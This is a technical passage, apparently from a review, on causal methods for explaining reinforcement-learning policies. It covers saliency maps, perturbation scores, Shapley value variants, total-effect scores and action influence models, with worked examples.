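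Li and colleagues tested this on 12 Atari games by hiding parts of the screen that a skilled demonstrator had used. In Pong they hid the opponent, and because the demonstrator hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, centre shots looked better in the logs than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, their method averaged 1.04 and beat the demonstrator in seven games. DQN, a standard algorithm, averaged 0.10 on the same logs.

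That gap overstates the damage from confounding. DQN also averaged only 0.13 when it played the masked games itself, without a demonstrator's confounded records, and in four of the 12 games it did better with those records than without them. The researchers stopped training after a million steps and note that DQN playing for itself usually starts to improve after three million. Much of the advantage may therefore come from learning faster. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the approach to continuous movements, using a hopping robot whose demonstrator knows the angle of its thigh joint but whose learner doesn't.

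### Why an agent's own experience is different

Schulte and Poupart argue that hidden common causes don't distort what an agent learns from its own actions. They prove that if we know every direct cause of an action, the probability of any outcome given those causes and the action is the same whether we observe the action or impose it. An agent that explores for itself has access to every input to its own policy, so the conditional probabilities it learns are causal.

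The condition can also hold offline. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) gives a test for this: whether the learner could have carried out the policy that generated the data, which requires it to observe everything that policy used. The coach and drone examples fail this test, but the Go program AlphaGo passed it when it first trained on games between human masters, because both players can see the whole board.

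The result covers questions about what an action will do, and about what a different action would have done, as long as the question isn't conditioned on the observed outcome. Questions that are conditioned on it require a causal model, even when the agent learned from its own experience. For example, if an athlete has just missed, the miss is evidence that the goalkeeper is fit, which changes the chances that anything else the athlete might have tried at that moment would have worked.

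An analyst who has a video of the agent but not its memory lacks the agent's advantage and is in the same position as the coach, no matter how the agent learned.

The argument also covers only the effects of actions, not whether the features an agent relies on are causes of anything. Agent A in the grass-sand maze could have learned entirely from its own experience and still have chosen its direction by the floor. Going left on grass led to the pill in every maze it trained in, so it was right about the effect of its action. The floor did not influence where the pill was, but training never penalised the agent for using the floor as a guide.

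## How is the effect of changing one input measured?

An analyst who can run the policy can measure an input's direct effect by replacing only that input in a recorded state, running the policy again and comparing the two outputs. Hidden common causes can't distort the result, and the analyst can test combinations that are missing from the log, such as sand with the pill on the left.

If the output is a number, such as a steering angle, the simplest score divides the change in the output by the change δ in the input:

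wᵢ(s) = |π(s₁, …, sᵢ + δ, …, sₘ) − π(s)| / δ

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, call this finite-difference score "associational" and prefer one that lets other state variables adjust to the change. The label is misleading because rerunning the policy on an altered input is an intervention. The score omits only the influence that passes through other variables.

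To describe a policy as a whole, we can average the effect of switching an input from x to x′ over N recorded states:

Eᵢ = (1/N) Σₛ |π(s with sᵢ = x′) − π(s with sᵢ = x)|

The absolute value matters, because under the exclusive-or policy the signed changes would cancel out.

Some averages look similar but involve no intervention. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the recorded states by a feature's value and compare the average output g in each group. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the size of their measure is

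Iᵢ = |E(g | sᵢ = 1) − E(g | sᵢ = 0)| × √(p₀p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states with each value. Take the two-signal controller, in which the valve copies the sensor S1 and the lamp S2 shows the wrong value in 1% of steps. With the valve as the output, the sensor scores 0.5 and the lamp 0.49. If we set the signals instead, the average effects are 1 and 0.

### Blurring part of the screen

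For agents that see images, changing a single pixel rarely tells us much. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region instead. They mix the current frame I with a blurred copy A, using a mask M that is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. They then run the policy on both frames and compute

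S = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

where π_u is the list of logits, the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities in its last step. Repeating this at every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 reruns. The scores, laid over the frame, form a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an input to which the network's output is most sensitive. A second map uses the network's estimate of future reward in place of the logits.

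The analyst blurs only the current frame. These agents have a memory, so a ball they saw clearly one frame earlier can still guide the action.

Greydanus and colleagues checked the method on a case with a known answer. They wrote an expert's preferred action into a few pixels at the top of the screen and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random values in those pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

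The same procedure works on memory. When the researchers shrank the memory vector by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout. They warn that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Similarly, a state variable may score high in one state and low in another because the decision was more finely balanced in the first.

### Which output to compare

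In an example by Wang and colleagues, an agent sees two numbers, s₁ and s₂, and picks an action a, all between −1 and 1. Its reward is 100s₂ + a·s₁. The best policy is to choose 1 when s₁ is zero or positive and −1 when it is negative, so only s₁ affects the action. But raising s₂ by 0.1 increases the expected return by 10, while raising a positive s₁ by 0.1 increases it by 0.1. The input that ranks first is therefore s₁ if the score is based on the action, but s₂ if it is based on the return.

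The difference in return between two actions is a better guide. Here this difference is 2s₁ for choosing 1 rather than −1, because s₂ cancels out.

A weakness of scores based on the chosen action is that they are zero unless the action changes. In a blackjack test, Wang and colleagues changed the total of the player's hand by one. In most steps the agent chose the same action, so the total scored zero in those steps, even though a player needs it to decide what to do. They still recommend the action-based score as the default and the return-based score as a supplement.

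Action probabilities can reveal changes too small to alter the agent's choice, but they barely move when the agent is confident. If the preferred of two actions has a logit 10 higher than the other and a change to the input cuts that gap to 6, its probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975. Logits show the change clearly, and Greydanus and colleagues found that they gave sharper maps. However, logits can change without affecting behaviour. If a blur raises the logits of all three actions by 2, the score above is ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 6, but the action probabilities do not change.

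Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found signs of this problem. Their agents output a Q-value for each action, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. They replaced the output layer's weights with random ones, which should greatly change any map that reflects the agent's decisions. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' formula changed relatively little. When they scored only the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to those weights.

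They also tested how well five methods found the pixels that mattered for the Q-value, which largely reflects how good the situation is, and for the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the average for that situation. SARFA, which looks for changes specific to the chosen action, did best on the advantage, while occlusion, which covers patches with a plain colour, did best on the Q-value. For example, the other methods regularly highlighted the displayed game score, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, but it's probably little help in deciding where to move next.

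### How far to move the input, and what to put in its place

The step size δ can also reverse the ranking of inputs. Suppose a policy outputs 0.5x₁, plus 1 if x₂ is above 0.7, and both inputs are 0.5. With δ = 0.1, x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. With δ = 0.3, x₁ still scores 0.5, but x₂ crosses the threshold and scores 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Wang and colleagues observed this sensitivity in a simulated car that accelerates at full power up to a critical point and then brakes at full force. The remaining distance determines when the car brakes, yet the score for that distance was zero except for about 20 time steps around the switch. Larger values of δ widened that window and lowered the peak, because the action changes by the same amount whatever the value of δ, and that change is divided by δ. They conclude that scores computed with different step sizes are not comparable. Scores for variables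 in different units are also hard to compare, since a step of 1 metre is not equivalent to a step of 1 kilometre per hour. Expressing δ as a fraction of each variable's range helps, although the range then depends on which states are recorded.

To change part of an image, the analyst has to choose what to replace it with. A grey square removes what was there but adds edges and a new colour. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. They chose blurring because it adds less, and they interpret it as making the policy less certain of an object's location. But a blurred ball is still centred on the same spot, so a policy that follows the ball's position might react weakly to the blur and strongly to a ball drawn somewhere else.

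Huber and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters. They started from a completely covered screen, uncovered pixels in the order given by a saliency map, and recorded how quickly the agent's output for its original action recovered. For the advantage in Pac-Man, SARFA maps scored 1.7 under a black cover, compared with 0.06 for random maps. Under a cover of random colours, SARFA maps scored −0.74, worse than the −0.22 for random maps. Making the SARFA maps with noise raised the score under random colours to 1.12, but those maps did about as badly as random ones under the black cover. A map made by blacking out pixels shows which pixels matter when they go black, and may not apply to other changes.

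### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time fails when any one of several inputs is enough to produce the action. Suppose the valve opens if either signal is on, and both are on. Switching off either one leaves the valve open, so each has a measured effect of zero, although switching off both would shut the valve.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, handle this by considering every subset of inputs. Imagine revealing the inputs to the policy one at a time in random order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment of its reveal:

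φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all sets C of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are revealed to the policy. In the either-signal example, if the signals are independent coin flips, the valve opens with probability 0.75 before either signal is revealed. Revealing the first signal raises this to 1, and revealing the second adds nothing. Each signal comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets ½ × 0.25 = 0.125.

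Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply this to the probability of an action. They list four requirements for a fair division of credit:

- the values add up to the difference between the probability with all inputs known and with none known
- inputs that always contribute equally get equal values
- an input that never contributes gets zero
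- if an agent follows one policy with some probability and another otherwise, its values are the corresponding weighted average.

Only Shapley values meet all four. They use action probabilities because averaging the numbers assigned to actions makes no sense. If 0 is left, 1 is stay and 2 is right, the average of left and right would be "stay".

The four requirements don't specify how to calculate v(C), and a network can't run with inputs missing. Analysts therefore average the network's output over possible values of the unknown inputs, in one of two ways. The conditional version draws these values from recorded states that match the known inputs. The interventional version sets the known inputs and draws the others from all recorded states.

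In the controller with exact copies, the lamp always matches the sensor, and each is on half the time. The table shows both versions for a step when both signals are on (state (1,1)).

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(S1 known) | 1 | 1 |
| v(S2 known) | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of S1 | ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 | ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 |
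| Shapley value of S2 | ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 | ½(0 + 0) = 0 |

The versions differ only in the third row, because the lit lamp counts as evidence about the sensor in the conditional version but not in the interventional version.

The result doesn't require the lamp to copy the sensor perfectly. If the lamp is wrong 5% of the time, the conditional values at (1,1) are 0.275 for the sensor and 0.225 for the lamp, so the lamp still gets almost half the credit even though the policy ignores it.

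Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional version, and one of their examples gives the same numbers. A car reads road signs showing a direction and a distance. It meets only two signs, and either feature is enough to identify the sign, so direction and distance get 0.25 each. If we knew that the car follows the direction and guesses when it can't see it, direction would get 0.5 and distance would get 0.

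They use the conditional version because it gives the closest possible approximation of the policy, in mean squared error, using only the known inputs. That makes it a good measure of what an observer needs to know to predict the action, but a poor measure of what drives the action. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) proves that conditional contributions mix direct and indirect effects, and the lamp has neither kind of effect in the original plant.

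The choice of output matters for Shapley values too. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a grid where moving north is always best. In one square, the agent's vertical position has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the predicted return because it indicates how far away the goal is, even though it has no influence on the action.

Beechey and colleagues explain outcomes by hiding inputs in one state, letting the agent act normally everywhere else, and comparing the resulting returns. At the car's first junction, both turns lead to the goal by equally long routes, so direction and distance get zero credit even though they determine the turn. At the second junction, where a wrong turn ends the episode, hiding both features lowers the expected return from 9 to 4, and each feature is credited with half of that drop, 2.5.

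Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical because the number of subsets doubles with each added input. A 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 inputs and 65,536 subsets, is about the largest case Beechey and colleagues could calculate exactly. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains networks to estimate the values instead.

### The case for the interventional version

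Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the correct one and that attempts to "improve" on it are a mistake. The argument rests on their distinction between an algorithm's inputs and the features those inputs describe. In the world, the lamp and the sensor may be related in any number of ways, but an analyst can type in one number without altering the other. If T is the set of inputs the analyst fixes, the expected output is

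E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where X_rest follows its ordinary distribution, with no conditioning on x_T. The right-hand side is the interventional v(T). Computing it requires no causal graph of the world, only the fact that the inputs cause the output.

They also tested both versions on linear functions, taking the correct contribution of input j to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). The interventional values had smaller errors, especially for inputs with a coefficient of zero. This is weaker support for the interventional version than it seems, because that formula is the interventional Shapley value for a linear function, and someone who preferred the conditional version would not accept it as the correct contribution.

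Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) ran two tests without this flaw in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. Using interventional rankings reduced the predicted risk much more than using conditional rankings, which for some applicants put features the model hardly used near the top. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional rankings recovered more of the 40 because they also gave credit to correlated genes the model hadn't used.

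Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether we want to explain the model or the process that produced the data. For a trained policy, we want to explain the model, which favours the interventional version.

### States that can't occur

The main objection is that this version runs the policy on impossible inputs. To get v(S2 known) = 0.5 in the table, we had to evaluate the controller with the lamp on and the sensor off, which never happens when the copy is exact. Many such cases arise with realistic agents. For example, Wang and colleagues flip the blackjack input for a usable ace (one that counts as 11) while keeping the rest of the hand fixed. If the hand is worth 8, the flipped input describes an impossible hand.

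In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) make the same objection to saliency maps, and also test the maps by altering the games themselves. A game draws its screen from an underlying state, and no state produces a screen with one blurred patch. They say that the network's function may not be well defined on such images. Strictly, it is defined, because the network returns an output for any image, but that output is extrapolated from training on screens the game can produce.

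For example, suppose a controller computes A = w₁S1 + w₂S2 and is trained by gradient descent to output 1 when both signals are on and 0 when both are off. Training brings w₁ + w₂ to 1 but leaves w₁ − w₂ unchanged, because the two signals are always equal and so every update shifts both weights by the same amount. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.1, the final weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the starting weights are swapped, the final weights are 0.3 and 0.7.

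The two controllers behave identically in every state they meet in training. At (1,1), the interventional Shapley values are 0.35 for the sensor and 0.15 for the lamp in the first controller, and the reverse in the second. These values are correct, because if the lamp fails while the sensor is on, the first controller will output 0.7 and the second 0.3. But only the random starting weights determined which signal ranks higher. The conditional values are 0.25 for both signals in both controllers, so they don't reveal this difference.

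On an off-distribution input, a perturbation score correctly measures how the network responds, but training never shaped that response. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the lamp breaks needs this measurement. For someone who wants to know what the agent has learned to rely on, it may be misleading, because the response may be left over from the random initialisation. In a deep network, the output may also change because the input as a whole is unusual, and the score then attributes the change to whichever variable the analyst altered.

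Beechey and colleagues consider such results uninterpretable. They add that trained networks tend to use every input a little, so the interventional version will rarely provide its main advantage, which is giving unused inputs a score of zero. They seem right about exact zeros, but a score near zero is still informative if the altered states are realistic.

### Keeping the replacements realistic

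Most remedies use only plausible replacement values. The simplest takes them from recorded states that match on the other inputs. With many inputs, few states match exactly, so analysts accept near matches or assume the data follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. Janzing and colleagues note that weighting states by similarity can work well with few variables, but that the distribution of one input given the others is otherwise hard to approximate.

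Generative models extend this to larger inputs. The analyst trains a second network on the logs to fill in the missing part of a state, then runs the policy on the completed versions. The explanation then depends on both networks, and an error in the generator can be mistaken for a property of the policy. The generator is also likely to be least reliable for rare combinations of inputs, which are the ones that distinguish the effects of correlated inputs.

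Even a perfect generator can't separate the effects of two signals that never differ in the data. When the sensor is on, the only realistic value for an exact copy is "on", so replacing either signal alone changes nothing and both score zero. Shapley values avoid the zeros by dividing the credit equally, but this split is a convention and doesn't show which signal the policy uses. Recent methods for explaining policies use the conditional version despite this limitation, including *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). *ReShap* does so because simply masking features can produce off-distribution states and unreliable scores.

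An analyst can also change correlated inputs together. Switching both the lamp and the sensor from on to off shuts the valve, so the pair has an effect of 1. This estimate is trustworthy because both combinations appear in the data, but it is coarser because it treats the lamp and the sensor as one variable.

Another approach is to hide some inputs at random during training, as de Haan and colleagues did with their imitators. The network then learns to respond to hidden inputs, so the analyst doesn't have to invent replacements for them. But this works only for agents whose developers planned for it. If an existing agent is retrained this way, the explanation will describe the new policy, which may use its inputs differently from the old one.

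## Should effects that pass through other state variables count?

Perturbation scores measure direct effects. Wang and colleagues think an explanation should also include the influence a variable has through other state variables. For example, humidity in a field may affect an irrigation agent's actions directly, because it is one of the agent's inputs, and indirectly, because it affects the weight of the crop, which is another input. They designed a score that measures the total effect through both routes.

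### Shifting a variable and letting the others adjust

The method explains one action in one recorded state:

1. Take a causal graph as given, from background knowledge or a causal discovery algorithm. It has arrows between state variables within a time step, arrows from each step to the next, and an arrow from every state variable to the action.
2. Fit an equation to the agent's recorded trajectories for each variable V, in the form V = f(direct causes of V) + U, where U is noise.
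3. Recover the noise terms for the step in question by subtracting each equation's prediction from the recorded value.
4. Shift one state variable by δ, keep the noise terms as they were, and recompute everything downstream, including the action.
5. Divide the change in the action by δ.

The score for state variable i is therefore

wᵢ = |A(do(Sᵢ = sᵢ + δ), u) − a| / δ

where a is the recorded action and u stands for the recovered noise terms. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues average the scores for a shift up and a shift down. The method as described also fits an equation for the action, although an analyst who has the policy could simply run it.

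A small example from their paper shows how much links between state variables can matter. The example sets S₂ = 2S₁ + U₂ and the action A = S₁ − 2S₂² + 3S₃ + U_A. In the recorded state, S₁ is 0.5 and S₂ is 0.86, so U₂ is −0.14. Raising S₁ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the action directly, but it also raises S₂ to 1.06, which lowers the action by 0.77. The action falls by 0.67 in total, and dividing the size of that change by 0.1 gives a score of 6.7. The ordinary perturbation score, which holds S₂ fixed, is 1. Lowering S₁ by 0.1 gives a score of 5.1, so the average over the two shifts is 5.9.

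The direct and total effects here have opposite signs. The policy raises the action when only S₁ increases, but increasing S₁ lowers the action once its effects on other state variables are included. The formula takes the absolute value, which removes this difference in sign.

To measure the influence of earlier steps, Wang and colleagues link copies of the graph, one per time step, and assume that the equations are the same at every step. They can then change a variable's value several steps back and trace the effects forward to the present action.

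### A car that reads only the distance to the goal

Their main argument for total effects comes from the simulated car that accelerates at full power and then brakes at full force. Its state consists of its velocity, the distance it has travelled (X) and the distance left to the goal (D). The policy uses only D. It accelerates while D is greater than the distance needed to stop from top speed, and brakes after that. (The equation printed in the paper appears to have these two cases swapped.)

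The assumed graph has an arrow from the distance travelled, X, to the distance remaining, D, because D is the length of the route minus X. X, D and the previous step's X all reach the same peak score of 0.502 around when the car starts to brake. An ordinary perturbation score for X would be zero throughout. Wang and colleagues consider this a failure of the ordinary score, since the remaining distance shrinks because the car moves along the road.

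The two scores match because a shift of δ in X moves D by exactly −δ, and the method averages over shifts in both directions. The score for X thus repeats the score for D and adds only that the two distances on the road always sum to the same length.

That fact doesn't determine which way the arrow points. The equation X = length − D fits the log just as well as D = length − X, with no noise in either direction. If we reverse the arrow, the score for X drops to zero and D's stays at 0.502. The same happens if we treat X and D as readings from two instruments, an odometer and a rangefinder, that both depend on the car's position. The policy is identical in all three cases, so whether X "drives" the braking depends on how the analyst drew the graph.

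The original arrow is reasonable if "distance travelled" means the car's actual position, because moving the car changes both distances. But then the score for X describes the road as well as the policy. To see what this costs, compare the car with a second one that reads only X and brakes when X reaches the point where the first car would brake. On this road the two cars behave identically. Their peak scores would be:

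| | Car that reads D | Car that reads X |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of X | 0 | 0.502 |
| Direct effect of D | 0.502 | 0 |
| Total effect of X | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Total effect of D | 0.502 | 0 |

If someone moves the goal 50 metres further away, the first car still stops at the goal and the second stops 50 metres short. We can predict this difference from the direct effects, but not from the total effect of X, which is the same for both cars.

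Total effects also depend on how far back we look. The score for the previous step's velocity was zero throughout, even though a faster car gets further. One time step is presumably too short for a small change in speed to carry the car past the critical point, but a change in speed a hundred steps earlier might well have altered the action.

### Does the method avoid impossible states?

Wang and colleagues also defend their approach by arguing that ignoring links between state variables produces invalid states. If an analyst shifts X and leaves D alone, the two distances no longer add up to the length of the road. Perturbation scores do have this problem, and the policy's response to an invalid state may mean little.

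But their own method has the same problem. When it shifts D, it leaves X unchanged, because the arrow runs only from X to D, so the distances again fail to add up. The state would be possible if the goal had moved, but the agent never trained on that task. Their method also produces the flipped ace in blackjack, which can describe an impossible hand.

Some conflict of this kind is inherent in interventions. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the usual philosophical account, in which a counterfactual event is produced by a "small miracle" that breaks the laws locally and cuts the event off from its causes. The alternative is to keep every law and suppose the background conditions were different. On this reading, if D had been smaller, the car must have been further along, so X would have been larger.

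Backtracking keeps the distances consistent, but it no longer isolates causes. In the original two-signal controller, an analyst who backtracks would reason that if the lamp had been off, the sensor would probably have read low and the valve would have stayed shut. The analyst would then credit the lamp with an action it doesn't affect. The worry about impossible states is a good reason to choose test inputs carefully, but not a reason to include indirect effects in an explanation of the policy.

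### Rain and a lunar lander

The irrigation experiment is a better argument for total effects because it includes a variable that is not an input to the policy. The agent uses humidity, crop weight and solar radiation to decide how much to water. Rain affects its decision only by changing the humidity. Wang and colleagues' method gives rain a score, which a method that only alters the policy's inputs cannot do.

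They also report a higher score for humidity than the ordinary method gives, because humidity also affects crop weight. We can use their published equations to check how much this adds. In the state they analyse, a small rise in humidity directly reduces irrigation by 0.60 per unit. The route through crop weight raises or lowers that figure by at most about 0.03 if the previous day's irrigation was between 0 and 1.4. Indirect routes matter much more for rain, whose total effect of about −0.42 is entirely indirect.

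In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, the two methods gave similar scores except for the craft's position and angle, which also affect whether its legs touch the ground. Wang and colleagues found three peaks in importance, which they interpret as free fall, adjustment and touchdown. They fitted linear equations to about 25,000 steps from 100 landings. Linear equations don't suit the leg sensors, which read either 0 or 1, because a small change in angle would shift the reading to a fraction between the two. Unless the analyst rounds the result, this is another impossible state.

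The method also needs variables that someone has already named. Lu and colleagues criticise it for requiring a known causal structure and abstract states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle with images and that errors in the fitted equations will bias the scores.

### Effects on the action and effects on its value

Because small shifts in blackjack often leave the action unchanged, Wang and colleagues also measure the change in the expected return, or Q-value:

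Qwᵢ = |Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)| / δ

Here s′ and a′ are the state and action after the shift has propagated through the graph. The noise in the player's hand is the randomness of the card draws, so the counterfactual has a different starting hand but the same cards drawn afterwards.

They trained the equations on 50,000 games and used this score to trace influence back through one of those games. For both the player's hand and the dealer's visible card, importance for the final decision stayed about the same whichever earlier step they shifted. This makes sense because the dealer's card stays the same throughout and an extra point in the player's hand carries over to every later total. Earlier actions mattered more the closer they were to the final decision. The policy has no memory of earlier hands, so they affect the final decision only through the state of the game.

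The value-based score can pick out the wrong variable, though. In the earlier example with the reward 100·S₂ + a·S₁, it ranks S₂ first although only S₁ affects the action. Wang and colleagues compare this to crop pests, which reduce the harvest without changing how much water the crop should get.

The same example shows a second problem. Suppose S₁ is −0.05, so the agent chooses −1 and the second term contributes 0.05. Raising S₁ by 0.1 makes the agent choose 1, and the second term again contributes 0.05. The action flips from one extreme to the other, so the action-based score for this shift is 20, but the value-based score is zero. At a decision boundary, the competing actions are worth about the same, so switching between them barely changes the value. Wang and colleagues attribute the high value-based scores at the start of one blackjack game to the state's closeness to the decision boundary,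 but closeness alone doesn't guarantee a high score.

### Which effect answers which question

People can reasonably ask for either the direct or the total effect. A mechanic who wants to know whether a faulty odometer could delay the car's braking needs the direct effect of X, which is zero. A passenger who asks whether the car would already be braking if it were ten metres further on needs the total effect. On the farm, an engineer deciding which sensors need a backup needs the direct effects, while a farmer who wants to know how much water the system will use in a dry month needs the total effect of rain.

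*FADO* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that predict an outcome. One kind of score shows which features the model uses, and the other shows which features to change in the world to get a different outcome.

The habit of calling direct scores "associational" probably comes from such models. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the word for the effect of changing one input to a predictive model. Their example is a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause more drownings. They prove that the inputs with a nonzero average effect on the prediction are exactly the direct causes of the real outcome if the data are faithful to the causal graph, the model reproduces the data's conditional probabilities exactly,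 no relevant variable is missing, and no input is an effect of the outcome.

A policy doesn't need these conditions, because it outputs the action itself rather than a prediction of something else. Wang and colleagues' label would be fair if they were explaining the harvest, but they are explaining the decision to water.

Confusing the two questions can leave the policy out of the explanation. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment meant to identify which state features matter for an agent's decisions. The experiment trains a model of the environment and scores each feature by how strongly it affects the next state, ∂s′/∂s, with the action as a separate input. With the same environment model, two agents with opposite policies would get the same score for the same state and action.

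### Dividing the credit with causal Shapley values

An analyst can also report both kinds of effect. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, adapt Shapley values to do this. Instead of drawing the unknown inputs from their usual distribution, as the interventional version does, the causal version lets them respond to the known ones as the causal graph dictates:

v(C) = E[f(X) | do(X_C = x_C)]

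When a feature joins the set C, the change in the average output has two parts. The direct part is the change from plugging in the feature's value while the distribution of the remaining features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts as a result. Averaging each part over all the orders in which features can join gives a direct and an indirect Shapley value.

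Pearl points out that holding variables constant is not enough on its own to isolate an indirect effect in the world, because the direct effect still operates. With a policy network, the analyst can isolate the indirect effect by leaving one input at its old value and supplying the new values of everything downstream of it.

The two-signal controller shows how the versions differ. The valve copies the sensor S1. In the original plant the lamp S2 copies the sensor, and in the rewired plant the sensor copies the lamp. We assume that the copying is perfect and both signals are on. Each cell gives the credit for S1 first and S2 second.

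| Shapley values | Original plant | Rewired plant |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

Only the two causal versions distinguish between the plants. In the rewired plant, the lamp's 0.25 is entirely indirect and the sensor's 0.25 is entirely direct. The asymmetric version counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects, so it gives all the credit to the root cause.

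However, the sensor's direct credit has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, although the valve responds to it exactly as before. Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, so any credit for indirect influence reduces the credit given elsewhere. Separating direct from indirect credit therefore doesn't describe the policy alone, and doing that still requires the interventional version. Wang and colleagues' scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they give both of the car's distances full credit. Causal Shapley values would split the credit equally between the distances, or give all of it to D if the arrow were reversed.

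Janzing and colleagues argue that an algorithm's inputs are separate from the features they describe. Heskes and colleagues know this argument but choose not to make that separation. They argue that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees on both days. Interventional values attribute both predictions almost entirely to the temperature. Causal values also credit the season, so they reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

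That may well be the explanation people prefer, though Heskes and colleagues say user studies still have to confirm it. It is weaker evidence about how the model works, because even if a model ignored the date and used only the temperature, causal values would still give the season credit for its influence on temperature.

The asymmetric version is also sensitive to arrows that have no effect. Under the exclusive-or policy with two independent signals, each signal gets a value of 0.25 when the valve opens. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first signal to the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 0.5, while the ordinary causal values stay at 0.25.

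Causal Shapley values need less information than a full causal graph. Heskes and colleagues require a partial order of the features and, for groups of features that can't be ordered, a judgement about whether a hidden common cause links them. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) estimates all the required effects from one fitted causal model. The package *shapr* (2025) computes several variants side by side. Because so many versions are in use, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which version they computed.

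### Influence through the agent's own earlier actions

Over several time steps, a variable can also affect an action through the agent's actions in between. For example, the cue at the start of the T-shaped maze made the memoryless agent keep to one wall, and its position at that wall later determined its turn. A single total effect of the cue on the turn would combine the agent's earlier choices with how the maze's dynamics translated those choices into later positions.

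*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these routes for a related question, the effect of one action on a final outcome. In a simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The researchers estimate an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition.

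The split relies on assumptions that logged data cannot confirm. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same observations but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. They remove this ambiguity by assuming that the noise terms are independent and affect outcomes in a consistent order. Wang and colleagues remove it by assuming that the noise in each equation is additive, which lets them recover a single noise value for each variable and replay the case with one thing changed.

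## What do causal models of agent and environment together explain?

Wang and colleagues' importance scores measure a variable's influence on the agent's action. Other researchers build causal models that extend past the action to its effects on the world and on reward. A typical explanation from such a model is that the agent built a barracks in order to train soldiers and destroy the enemy's base. This explanation describes the effects of building the barracks, and a model can be right about those effects without containing any information about what caused the agent to build it.

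### Graphs with actions on the arrows

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow between variables belongs to an action. Their main example is an agent that plays a reduced version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. The agent has four actions and nine state variables. One path through its graph is

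workers → supply depots → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

The first arrow applies when the agent builds a depot, the second when it trains marines, and the third when it attacks. The agent earns the reward by destroying things.

The researchers draw the graph by hand and fit the equations to the agent's stored experience during training. Each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it. For example, the number of army units after "train marines" is a function of the numbers of depots and barracks, and the researchers update that equation using only steps in which the agent trained marines.

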